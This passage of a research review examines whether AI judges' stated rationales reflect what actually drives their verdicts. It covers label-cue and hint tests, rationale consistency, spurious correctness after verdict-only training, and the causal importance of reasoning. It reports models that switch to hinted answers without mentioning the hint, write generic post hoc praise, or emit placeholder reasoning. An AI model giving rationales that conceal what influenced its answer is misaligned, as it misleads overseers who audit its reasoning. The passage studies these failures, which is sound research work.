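| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is much less clear that the judges responded to their content. If the judges had simply favoured whichever summary was labelled as a language model's, flipping the labels should have moved them towards summary 2. Instead, every judge moved towards summary 1 in both conditions. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this inconsistently. Their main text reports that flipped labels had almost no effect, because it counts only movement towards summary 2, while their appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring on summary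 1.

A cue is also most likely to change the verdict when the two options are nearly tied. When the two summaries were identical except for their labels, the judges called a tie in at least 976 of 1,000 cases. When one summary actually came from a traditional program, they chose the language model's summary in at least 970.

To measure how much the explanations changed, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where the verdict stayed the same as in Blind and converted both explanations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They defined the distance between the explanations as $(1-\cos)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges. They take this as substantial rewriting, but I would be wary of the figure.

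By the formula, a distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, but two explanations of the same pair would normally have a positive similarity, and so a distance below 0.5. By a second measure, the wording leaned towards the label's side even though the verdict hadn't changed about 43% of the time for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three.

As the first of two remedies, Tapwal and colleagues had the judge consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Without labels, the judges then called a tie in 710 to 840 cases. With the Truth labels, ties fell to between 76 and 215, and the number of times Mistral chose summary 1 rose from 206 to 920. Naming criteria therefore gave little protection against the labels, perhaps because the prompt still asked for the verdict before the explanation.

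The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge fix its evidence before it scores. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it may no longer change, and the totals decide the verdict. The number of ties in 1,000 decisions hardly moved when labels appeared:

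| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 937 | 925 | 923 | 928 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 924 | 920 | 917 | 917 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 824 | 825 | 823 | 816 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 885 | 872 | 875 | 879 | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 897 | 895 | 897 | 890 | 15% |

The remedy also reduced the effect of padding on verdicts. When the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text, at most 2% of verdicts moved towards it with the remedy, compared with 4% to 11% with the plain prompt.

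This result is promising, but the stability comes mostly from answering "Tie". That answer is right for these pairs but would be wrong for the water notice. It is still unclear whether fixed evidence also makes verdicts depend on their stated reasons when one answer is clearly better. The study covers only summaries and small models, and it reports no confidence intervals.

### The dispute over unmentioned hints

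Many claims that models' reasoning is unfaithful rest on a version of the cue test in which the cue hints at a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, the researcher counts its reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and the reasons it does list may still have influenced it.

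They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Then they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings and up to 60% in one. They also sampled the same question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the answer, extra samples hardly raised that chance.

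Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in its presence. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)] \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)]$$

To measure the indirect effect, one removes the hint but keeps the reasoning it produced. For a judge, this would mean deleting the note that an expert wrote B and checking whether the rationale written with the note present still shifts the verdict towards B. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

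This shows that a verdict can depend on reasoning that doesn't mention a hint, but not that the reasoning is candid. A judge might read the expert note, write that B is "more thorough" and then pick B because of that sentence. Its verdict would depend on its rationale, but the rationale wouldn't reveal why the judge favoured B. Hint tests measure whether the rationale discloses such an influence, while edits and mediation tests measure whether the verdict depends on the rationale. Someone who audits a judge for bias needs disclosure as well, and knowing that one of 16 rationales would have mentioned the note hardly helps.

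Even whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer is difficult to measure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three classifiers to check whether reasoning acknowledged a hint in 10,276 cases where 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models for the cases that the search missed raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 69.7%. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. The ranking of models also changed with the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

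Young traces much of the gap to passages in which a model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the question, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgment because the hint appears, while Claude does not because the model presents the hint as incidental. Both readings are defensible, and Young had no human labels to decide between them. But in every case in the collection, the model switched from its earlier answer to the hinted one, which is some reason to doubt its claim that it reached B independently.

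Results also vary with the models and hints. Zaman and Srivastava's small models almost never mentioned hints in metadata, whereas *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study to Young's, found that larger reasoning models acknowledged them in 69.9% of cases by Claude's count. *CRoS* (2026) still uses a hint test, but with sensible precautions. The hints point to wrong answers, the model must have answered correctly without them, and the questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by chance. A judge choosing between two answers could easily land on the hinted one by chance, so tests on judges have to swap the cue between the answers and compare any shift with how often the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed.

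## Do rationales get worse under verdict-only training?

The theorem by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to hope that rewarding right verdicts will favour sound reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues call it a misconception to expect good critiques to follow from correct outcomes. Three groups tested this in 2026 by scoring judges' rationales before and after training. They mostly found that the rationales got worse, but one judge's hardly changed.

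### Counting the annotators' reasons

The best-known result is in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where Wang and colleagues introduce rationale consistency, the share of the human annotators' reasons that a judge recovers. To build the test, they had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into single reasons. They told it to keep concrete faults, merge duplicates, and drop neutral remarks, vague impressions and comments that contradict each other. The test has 1,000 pairs, a quarter each from code, science, general and multilingual requests. Each pair has three to seven reasons, 4.37 on average.

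In one pair, the user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. The second answer says no source supports the story. From three annotators' comments, GPT-5 extracted three faults, all in the first answer: it gives no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never properly denies the user's claim, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. GPT-5 dropped a comment that the second answer was "less subjective".

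The judge under test then lists its own reasons, usually five, in order of importance, before it gives a verdict. A meta-judge (a model that grades a judge's rationale) compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A reason that is missing, contradicted or too vague to locate the problem gets 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, and the best total under that rule is the score for the pair. If $S_k$ is this total for pair $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of human reasons, then over $N$ pairs

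$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Suppose the annotators of the water notice gave three reasons: B has the wrong day, B breaks the word limit, and B adds formatting nobody asked for. A judge writes that B gives Thursday instead of Friday, that B is too long and over-formatted, and that A is friendlier. The first remark fully matches a reason and scores 1. The second might score 0.75 against either the word limit or the formatting, but it can count towards only one of them. The third matches nothing. The pair scores 1.75 / 3, or about 0.58. Without the one-to-one rule it would score 0.83, and judges could score well by writing broad complaints that cover several faults.

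The formula measures only how much of the human list the judge recovers, so an invented reason can lower the score only by taking up one of the five places on the judge's list. The human list pools the comments of several people, so even a careful human judge working alone would probably miss some of it.

### What 19 models recovered

Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models with more accurate verdicts generally had higher consistency, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, yet o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but well behind it in consistency. The strongest models differed little in accuracy but still differed in consistency.

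The earlier example of the advertisements for Tips, where o3 recovered three of the four human reasons and o3-mini none, comes from this comparison. It also shows two weaknesses of the measure. One of the reasons credited to o3 is that the winning answer leaves out the idea of playing "in advance". This is a fault in the answer o3 chose, so it doesn't help explain the verdict. Another human reason is that the losing answer breaks the limit of 100. The user wrote "count limit 100" without giving a unit, and the annotators took this to mean characters. The losing answer would have met a limit of 100 words.

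The scores don't seem to depend much on which model does the matching. When the researchers replaced their usual meta-judge, a Qwen model, with DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of scores agreed closely ($R^2$ = 0.983). Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either would agree with a person. The researchers describe a human check on 93 cases, but it covered how comments were split into reasons, not how those reasons were matched. A second test, which they built from 207 pairs of creative texts with different annotators, ranked the models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect).

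Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is likely to confuse readers who know the term from AI safety. There it usually means a model pretends to have the goals its developers want, typically so that training won't change its real goals. As far as anyone can tell, a judge that credits an answer for its emoji isn't pretending anything. "Spurious correctness" describes the same observation without suggesting a motive.

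### The decline during training

In their training experiment, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO on HelpSteer3 twice, changing only the reward. One run rewarded only correct verdicts, and the other also rewarded reasons that matched the annotators'. The rewards for correct verdicts were nearly identical in the two runs, but the score for matching reasons fell steadily in the verdict-only run and ended about 24% below that of the other run.

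Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on the HelpSteer3 reasons, a 16% drop, and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on creative writing, a 30% drop. HelpSteer3 has 4.37 human reasons per pair, so the judge recovered about 1.1 of them per pair before training and about 0.9 after. It was already missing most of the human reasons, and training made this moderately worse.

The researchers don't report confidence intervals. If consistency varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible guess for a score between 0 and 1, the standard error of the change would be about 0.013 on the 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and 0.029 on the 207 creative ones. Both declines are more than twice their standard errors, so the choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain them. Random variation between training runs still might. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-14B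 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but report consistency before and after training for only one, which they don't name.

The larger drop on creative writing fits the argument that a verdict-only reward does the most harm where the right criterion is debatable. But the creative writing test was also outside the training data, which could explain the larger drop just as well.

### From evidence to generic praise

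Wang and colleagues also sorted the judge's reasons into three kinds: those that cite concrete evidence, such as the location of an error; those that name a criterion without locating the problem ("the code has a logical error"); and generic remarks or comments on style ("Response B is more detailed"). Before training, most reasons cited evidence. Verdict-only training shifted the mix towards the other two kinds.

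They then had DeepSeek-R1 check every reason for seven flaws, including attention to style alone, unverifiable claims, and conclusions that don't follow. Praise of one answer with no comparison to the other changed most, rising from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Unverifiable claims and remarks about style alone also became more common.

The researchers take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign of post hoc justification, meaning that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. A count of flaws can't establish this. A judge might compare the two answers carefully and still write only about the winner's merits, since it isn't rewarded for discussing the loser.

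The flaw rates and the fall in consistency are also less independent than they look. The human lists for HelpSteer3 contain only faults, so a judge that stops criticising the loser and starts praising the winner will probably match fewer of them, even when it has noticed the same things. The lists for creative writing also include strengths, so this can explain less of the decline there. One of the researchers' examples shows how much wording can matter. A user wants a list of moves for a fighting-game character, and answer B leaves out the section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge pointed out that A includes this section, and the meta-judge gave it credit. After verdict-only training, the judge made nearly the same point by praising A for including all the required sections, which it listed, but it got no credit.

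In another example, the trained judge praises an answer for using the right option of a programming tool, but that option doesn't exist. The untrained judge had made the same mistake, so training didn't introduce it. The untrained judge's consistency was higher because it had also noticed that the option in the other answer was wrong.

The decline is still real, since "A includes all the required sections" is less useful to a reader than "B has no section on unique abilities". But part of the measured loss may come from less specific reporting of the judge's findings rather than less careful evaluation.

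### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, asked a narrower question: when the verdict is right, does the rationale give the decisive reason? Their measure looks only at right verdicts. Let $v_i$ be the verdict on pair $i$, $v_i^*$ the label, and $m_i$ the meta-judge's decision, which is 1 if the rationale agrees with a reference rationale and 0 if it doesn't. Then

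$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } v_i = v_i^* \text{ and } m_i = 0}{\text{number of pairs with } v_i = v_i^*}$$

The meta-judge, Gemini 3 Pro, first identifies the decisive factors in the reference rationale and then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly includes them. A rationale fails if it mentions them only vaguely, or if it cites an answer's tone as the problem when the reference cites an arithmetic error. Unlike rationale consistency, this measure gives each pair an all-or-nothing result and ignores minor reasons.

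The table gives verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 and spurious correctness on three tests, both as percentages, for most of the models that Lai and colleagues evaluated without training them.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
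| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
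| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than 7 points across these models, while spurious correctness varies by more than 50. Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking before judging reduces spurious correctness. This holds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 does worse with thinking on all three tests.

RRM-32B and one of the RM-R1 judges, both trained with rewards for correct verdicts, have the highest rates in the table. That training may have raised their rates, but the table doesn't include the models they started from, so the rates may have been just as high before it.

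### Two judges, two outcomes

Lai and colleagues did run the comparison that is missing for RRM and RM-R1. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with a verdict-only reward on a mixture of general, mathematical, coding and HelpSteer3 pairs. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Each cell shows the score before and after training, in per cent:

| Test | 8B accuracy | 8B spurious | 14B accuracy | 14B spurious |
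|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 |
| PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 |

For the 14B judge, spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every test, while its verdicts barely improved. For the 8B judge, spurious correctness changed by about 2 points at most. If the HelpSteer3 test has about 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the change is nearly 2 points, so the small fall there is well within the noise.

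Since the measure covers only right verdicts, it can stay flat while the judge gets better overall. On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge gave both the right verdict and an acceptable rationale on 66.1% of all pairs, up from 62.4%. The share with the right verdict and a poor rationale also rose, from about 20.3% to 23.1%. More than half of the net gain in right verdicts therefore came with acceptable rationales, which is roughly what one would expect from the theorem by Wen and colleagues. For the 14B judge, the share with both the right verdict and an acceptable rationale fell from 70.2% to 62.5%.

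Lai and colleagues treat the 14B result as confirmation that optimising for outcomes encourages superficial reasoning, but their 8B result gives that conclusion little support. The 14B judge did lose its advantage over the 8B judge. Before training, its spurious correctness was 4 to 8 points lower. Afterwards the two were within about 3 points of each other on every test, and the 14B judge was slightly worse on two of them. Perhaps the reward pushes judges towards whatever level of care the training pairs require, so that a judge that starts out more careful declines more, but two judges are far too few to tell.

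### How far to trust the references

Gemini 3 Pro wrote this benchmark's reference rationales, graded the judges against them, and was itself one of the judges tested. It scored best by a wide margin, probably because its grading favours rationales argued the way it argues. Its rate of 1.6% on PPE-Preference is especially hard to take at face value, because only 62.7% of its verdicts there were right, against 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This overlap in roles casts doubt on its rank, and perhaps on that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it matters less for the two trained judges, since the references and the grader were the same before and after training.

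The reference rationales differ in quality between tests. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of three human annotators into one rationale and had to accept their findings as true. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference had no human comments, so Gemini saw the label and explained why the preferred answer was better. If it found no material difference, it was told to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. These references are themselves post hoc justifications. On PPE-Preference, each label is one visitor's vote, and nobody knows whether the visitor had the reason Gemini gave. The HelpSteer3 result therefore deserves the most weight, and there the 14B judge got worse by almost 7 points.

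To check Gemini's grading, human annotators graded 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales from HelpSteer3, all apparently written before training. Gemini's F1 score against their decisions was 0.90. A grader that passed every rationale would score 0.75 if 40% of them failed, which was the rate for this judge. But if verdict-only training makes rationales shorter or vaguer, Gemini's error rate on them could be different, which would distort the comparison.

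Even perfect grading would measure only agreement with a reference. A rise in spurious correctness is evidence that the stated reasons have become less sound or less complete, but it doesn't show that the verdict no longer depends on them.

### A near-replication, and some contrary signs

In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper decline in a different kind of judge. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, marks which are material, turns those into a rubric (a list of criteria for the comparison), applies it, and then gives a verdict. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 50,000 such judgments by a much larger Qwen model. Then they ran 200 steps of GRPO, with one variant rewarding only the verdict. They tested the models on HelpSteer3 pairs on which the annotators agreed, with references that another Qwen model had written in the same format.

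| Stage | Accuracy | Reference evidence recovered | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| After imitation | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| After verdict-only training | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |

Verdict-only training doubled spurious correctness and raised accuracy by half a point. In a separate comparison by Chen and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style is meant to mislead the judge. One would expect this if the judge had come to rely more on surface cues.

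This decline looks worse than it would for an ordinary judge because the model had just learned by imitation to write in the style of the references. Training that no longer rewarded that style undid about half of the gain, but the judge still recovered more of the evidence than it had with prompting alone.

The judge also listed fewer differences per pair, 2.5 on average compared with 3.2 before, a 22% drop. The share of evidence it recovered fell by 21%. The two figures may come from different test pairs, but they suggest that the judge recovered less evidence because it stopped sooner, and that what it did write was nearly as good as before. Shorter lists can't explain the result in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, because that test required a fixed number of reasons.

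All three studies used judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and they share much of their data because the judges were all trained and tested on HelpSteer3. The results are therefore not independent confirmations, even though they agree more often than not on the direction of the change.

Sun and colleagues report a contrary result. They scored judges on the same HelpSteer3 reasons, using a measure that also rewards putting the matching reasons near the top of the list. A judge trained without their pairs contrasting good and bad rationales for the same right verdict scored 0.2212, slightly above its base model's 0.2059. But this was not a clean test of verdict-only training, because Sun and colleagues say they still selected the remaining training pairs partly for the quality of their rationales. The judge also learned from a fixed set of judgments, some by GPT-4o, rather than from rewards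 for its own rollouts. Imitating a stronger model's better judgments could easily account for the gain.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports another mild exception. After models that judge how persuasive an image is were trained with a reward for the answer alone, their rationales agreed with their decisions about 2 percentage points more often than before. This result concerns whether a rationale supports its verdict, not whether the rationale is sound.

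*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports the opposite for models that solve problems involving images. With a reward for the final answer alone, the share of outputs whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 6% at step 60 of training to 19% at step 140. These models weren't comparing answers, so the figures don't apply directly to judges. But most of the increase came late in training, so a study of a short run could have missed it.

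## Does the answer still depend on the reasoning as training goes on?

To find out whether a judge's verdicts come to depend less on its reasoning, one has to alter the reasoning at different stages of training and see whether the verdict changes. A fall in rationale consistency doesn't show whether that dependence has weakened.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied this question in language models that solve puzzles. None of the models compared two answers, but they were trained much as most judges are, using GRPO with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

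### Causal importance and sufficiency

Their first measure, causal importance, comes from cutting the reasoning short. Suppose a model writes $T$ tokens of reasoning and then gives answer $y$. The experimenter keeps only the first $k$ tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability $p_k$ that it gives $y$. With the full reasoning, the probability is $p_T$. If the answer depends on the reasoning, $p_k$ should stay well away from $p_T$ for much of the text. Yu and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and average it over all the cuts:

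$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

For two yes-or-no probabilities, the divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

The second measure, sufficiency, asks whether an outsider could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The experimenter deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text to an answer twice. If $a_1$ is its answer when it can see the question and $a_2$ is its answer when it can't, then

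$$\text{sufficiency} = \begin{cases}1 & a_1 = a_2\\ 0 & a_1 \neq a_2\end{cases}$$

Causal importance tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and sufficiency comes close to testing whether the reasoning supports the answer. Neither tests whether the reasoning is sound, since an invented fact can change a model's answer and also lead a second model to the same answer.

### Two judges with the same verdict

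Suppose two judges read the water notice and both choose A with a final probability of 0.95. The first gives A a probability of 0.92 before writing anything. The second starts undecided and moves towards A as it writes. The table uses only six cuts to keep the arithmetic short. One of them is the empty start, which the formula leaves out.

| Share of rationale written | First judge, probability of A | Divergence from 0.95 | Second judge, probability of A | Divergence from 0.95 |
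|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.142 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.106 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.059 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 0.000 | 0.85 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.001 | | 0.054 |

The first judge's rationale makes almost no difference to its verdict, while the second judge's rationale largely determines its verdict. The second judge's score is still small because, with only two answers to choose from, an undecided judge already gives its eventual choice a probability of 0.5. Even if the probability stayed there until the last word of the rationale and then jumped to 1, the score would be only about 0.22. In a puzzle with many possible answers, the probability can climb from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the score can approach 0.69. A threshold that suits puzzles would therefore be too high for most judges.

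The average can also mislead, so the full curve of probabilities is more informative. A third judge might point out the wrong day in its first sentence, raising the probability of its verdict from 0.50 to 0.95, and then elaborate for four more sentences. It would score 0.024, less than half the second judge's score, although its verdict depended entirely on a stated reason.

### Results on 40 puzzles

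ReasoningGym is a collection of more than 100 types of automatically generated problems, each with a program that scores answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 types on which their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, initially performed neither very poorly nor almost perfectly, and they preferred tasks with many possible answers to tasks with two. They trained on 20,000 examples per task, with eight rollouts per prompt and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

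Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. Each score held steady or rose on slightly more than half of the tasks, though tasks that began with low scores rarely improved. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't guarantee reasoning that matters to the answer, but these results don't show that it generally destroys such reasoning.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. The 50-point threshold is only a rough guide. Training the same way on the hardest level of MATH raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and still raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

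They also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the direct model finished about 5 points ahead of the reasoning model on average. Where at least one score ended high, the reasoning model led by 18 points. This is good evidence that the two scores measure something real, because the comparison doesn't rely on cutting or grading any text.

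Some of the remaining reasoning was empty. By the end of training, a Llama model's reasoning on futoshiki, a number puzzle, was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the task.

A causal importance near zero may mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it. But the score is also near zero when the probability stays flat at a low level, as it would if the model were guessing both before and after its reasoning. Since accuracy on some of these tasks stayed low, guessing may explain part of the result.

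### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write out worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
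|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Reasoning could evidently help on these puzzles, but the model in the comparison with direct answering hadn't found any reasoning that did.

The second remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the reward for a right answer:

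$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\cdot\text{sufficiency} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\cdot\text{causal importance}$$

To save computation, the researchers estimated causal importance from ten cuts instead of one per token. Weights of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also computed a stricter score after removing paraphrases of the question, and it rose too.

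Higher scores did not always mean better reasoning. In one printed example, the model rewarded for causal importance must find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It fills two long lists with seemingly random numbers and answers 557. The model rewarded for sufficiency counts ten swaps for each of two patterns but answers −1, although three swaps would solve its string. The formulas allow this because, with a weight of 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a right answer with insufficient reasoning.

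The second remedy may not work outside puzzles. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation, trained with a similar bonus for decisions that changed when its reasoning was removed or shortened. The model's measured dependence on its reasoning was 0.126 before training and 0.080 afterwards, which the paper treats as no real change.

### Following the reasoning step by step

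The 40-task comparison uses only the start and end of training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also tracked reasoning at the steps in between, on problems in mathematics, science and graphs. A language model labelled each rollout as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the reasoning contained what was needed to justify the answer and was consistent with it. They call this faithfulness, but the labels measure whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

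In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight mathematics problems. Llama reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points. Throughout training, a much smaller share of Llama's right answers than of Qwen's came with aligned reasoning. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. In science and on graph problems, the aligned share didn't separate the two model families nearly as well, so they had to combine it with a measure of how varied the aligned reasoning was.

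They also tried supervised training on worked reasoning for about 43,500 problems before reinforcement learning. This step raised the aligned share and allowed Llama to learn from scarce data, whereas training on the final solutions to the same problems did not. The result agrees with Yu and colleagues' first remedy, although the two studies measured different properties.

As training goes on, a model's reasoning may disclose more of what influenced its answer without the answer depending more on the reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for up to 800 steps on various mixtures of tasks and tested how well a second model could detect the influence of a hint by reading the reasoning. Averaged over the two models, the score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 to 0.17 within the first 300 steps. After that it changed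 by between −0.04 and +0.09. The early figures use the best checkpoint in each run, so noise probably inflates them. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, and they found no sign that answers depended more on the reasoning. A judge could likewise become easier to audit for bias while its verdicts depended no more on its rationales than before.

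### What carries over to judges

No published study appears to have applied these tests to a generative judge at successive checkpoints, so evidence on whether verdict-only training makes the verdict depend less on the rationale has to come from related cases.

Judges' accuracy gains seem to fall in the range where the puzzle results were poor. A judge that guesses between two answers is already right half the time, so its accuracy can hardly rise by more than 50 points. J1's largest gain in the benchmark results given earlier was about 19 points. Yu and colleagues also avoided two-option tasks where they could, so they have the least evidence on the tasks most like judging.

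*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) compared two-option and open-ended versions of the same task in models that use latent reasoning, which means they work through a problem in internal numerical states instead of words. As training went on, replacing those states with others changed the answer less and less often in the two-option version of a set of school mathematics problems, but more and more often in the open-ended version. This fits the idea that a choice between two answers encourages shortcuts. But the models had only 124 million parameters and were trained with supervised learning, without a reward for right answers.

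The evidence from models closer to judges is mixed. Han and colleagues compared finished models within the same family and found that reinforcement learning after supervised training can make reasoning less faithful even when accuracy does not fall. But unfaithful outputs were most common in mathematics and code, and less common when models decided whether a scientific paper was acceptable, their closest task to judging.

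*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on an actual judge. This judge also reasons in internal states, guided by a rubric. For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one criterion to favour a particular answer and measured the judge's preference at every tenth of its reasoning. By the end, the log-odds of the judge preferring that answer had risen by 4.58. When they restored the original criterion but kept the reasoning produced under the changed one, the shift was still 2.75, enough to take an undecided judge from 50% to 94%. The judge's verdicts therefore depended on its reasoning. However, it had learned by imitating written assessments, and the researchers tested only the finished model.

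### A checkpoint study of judges

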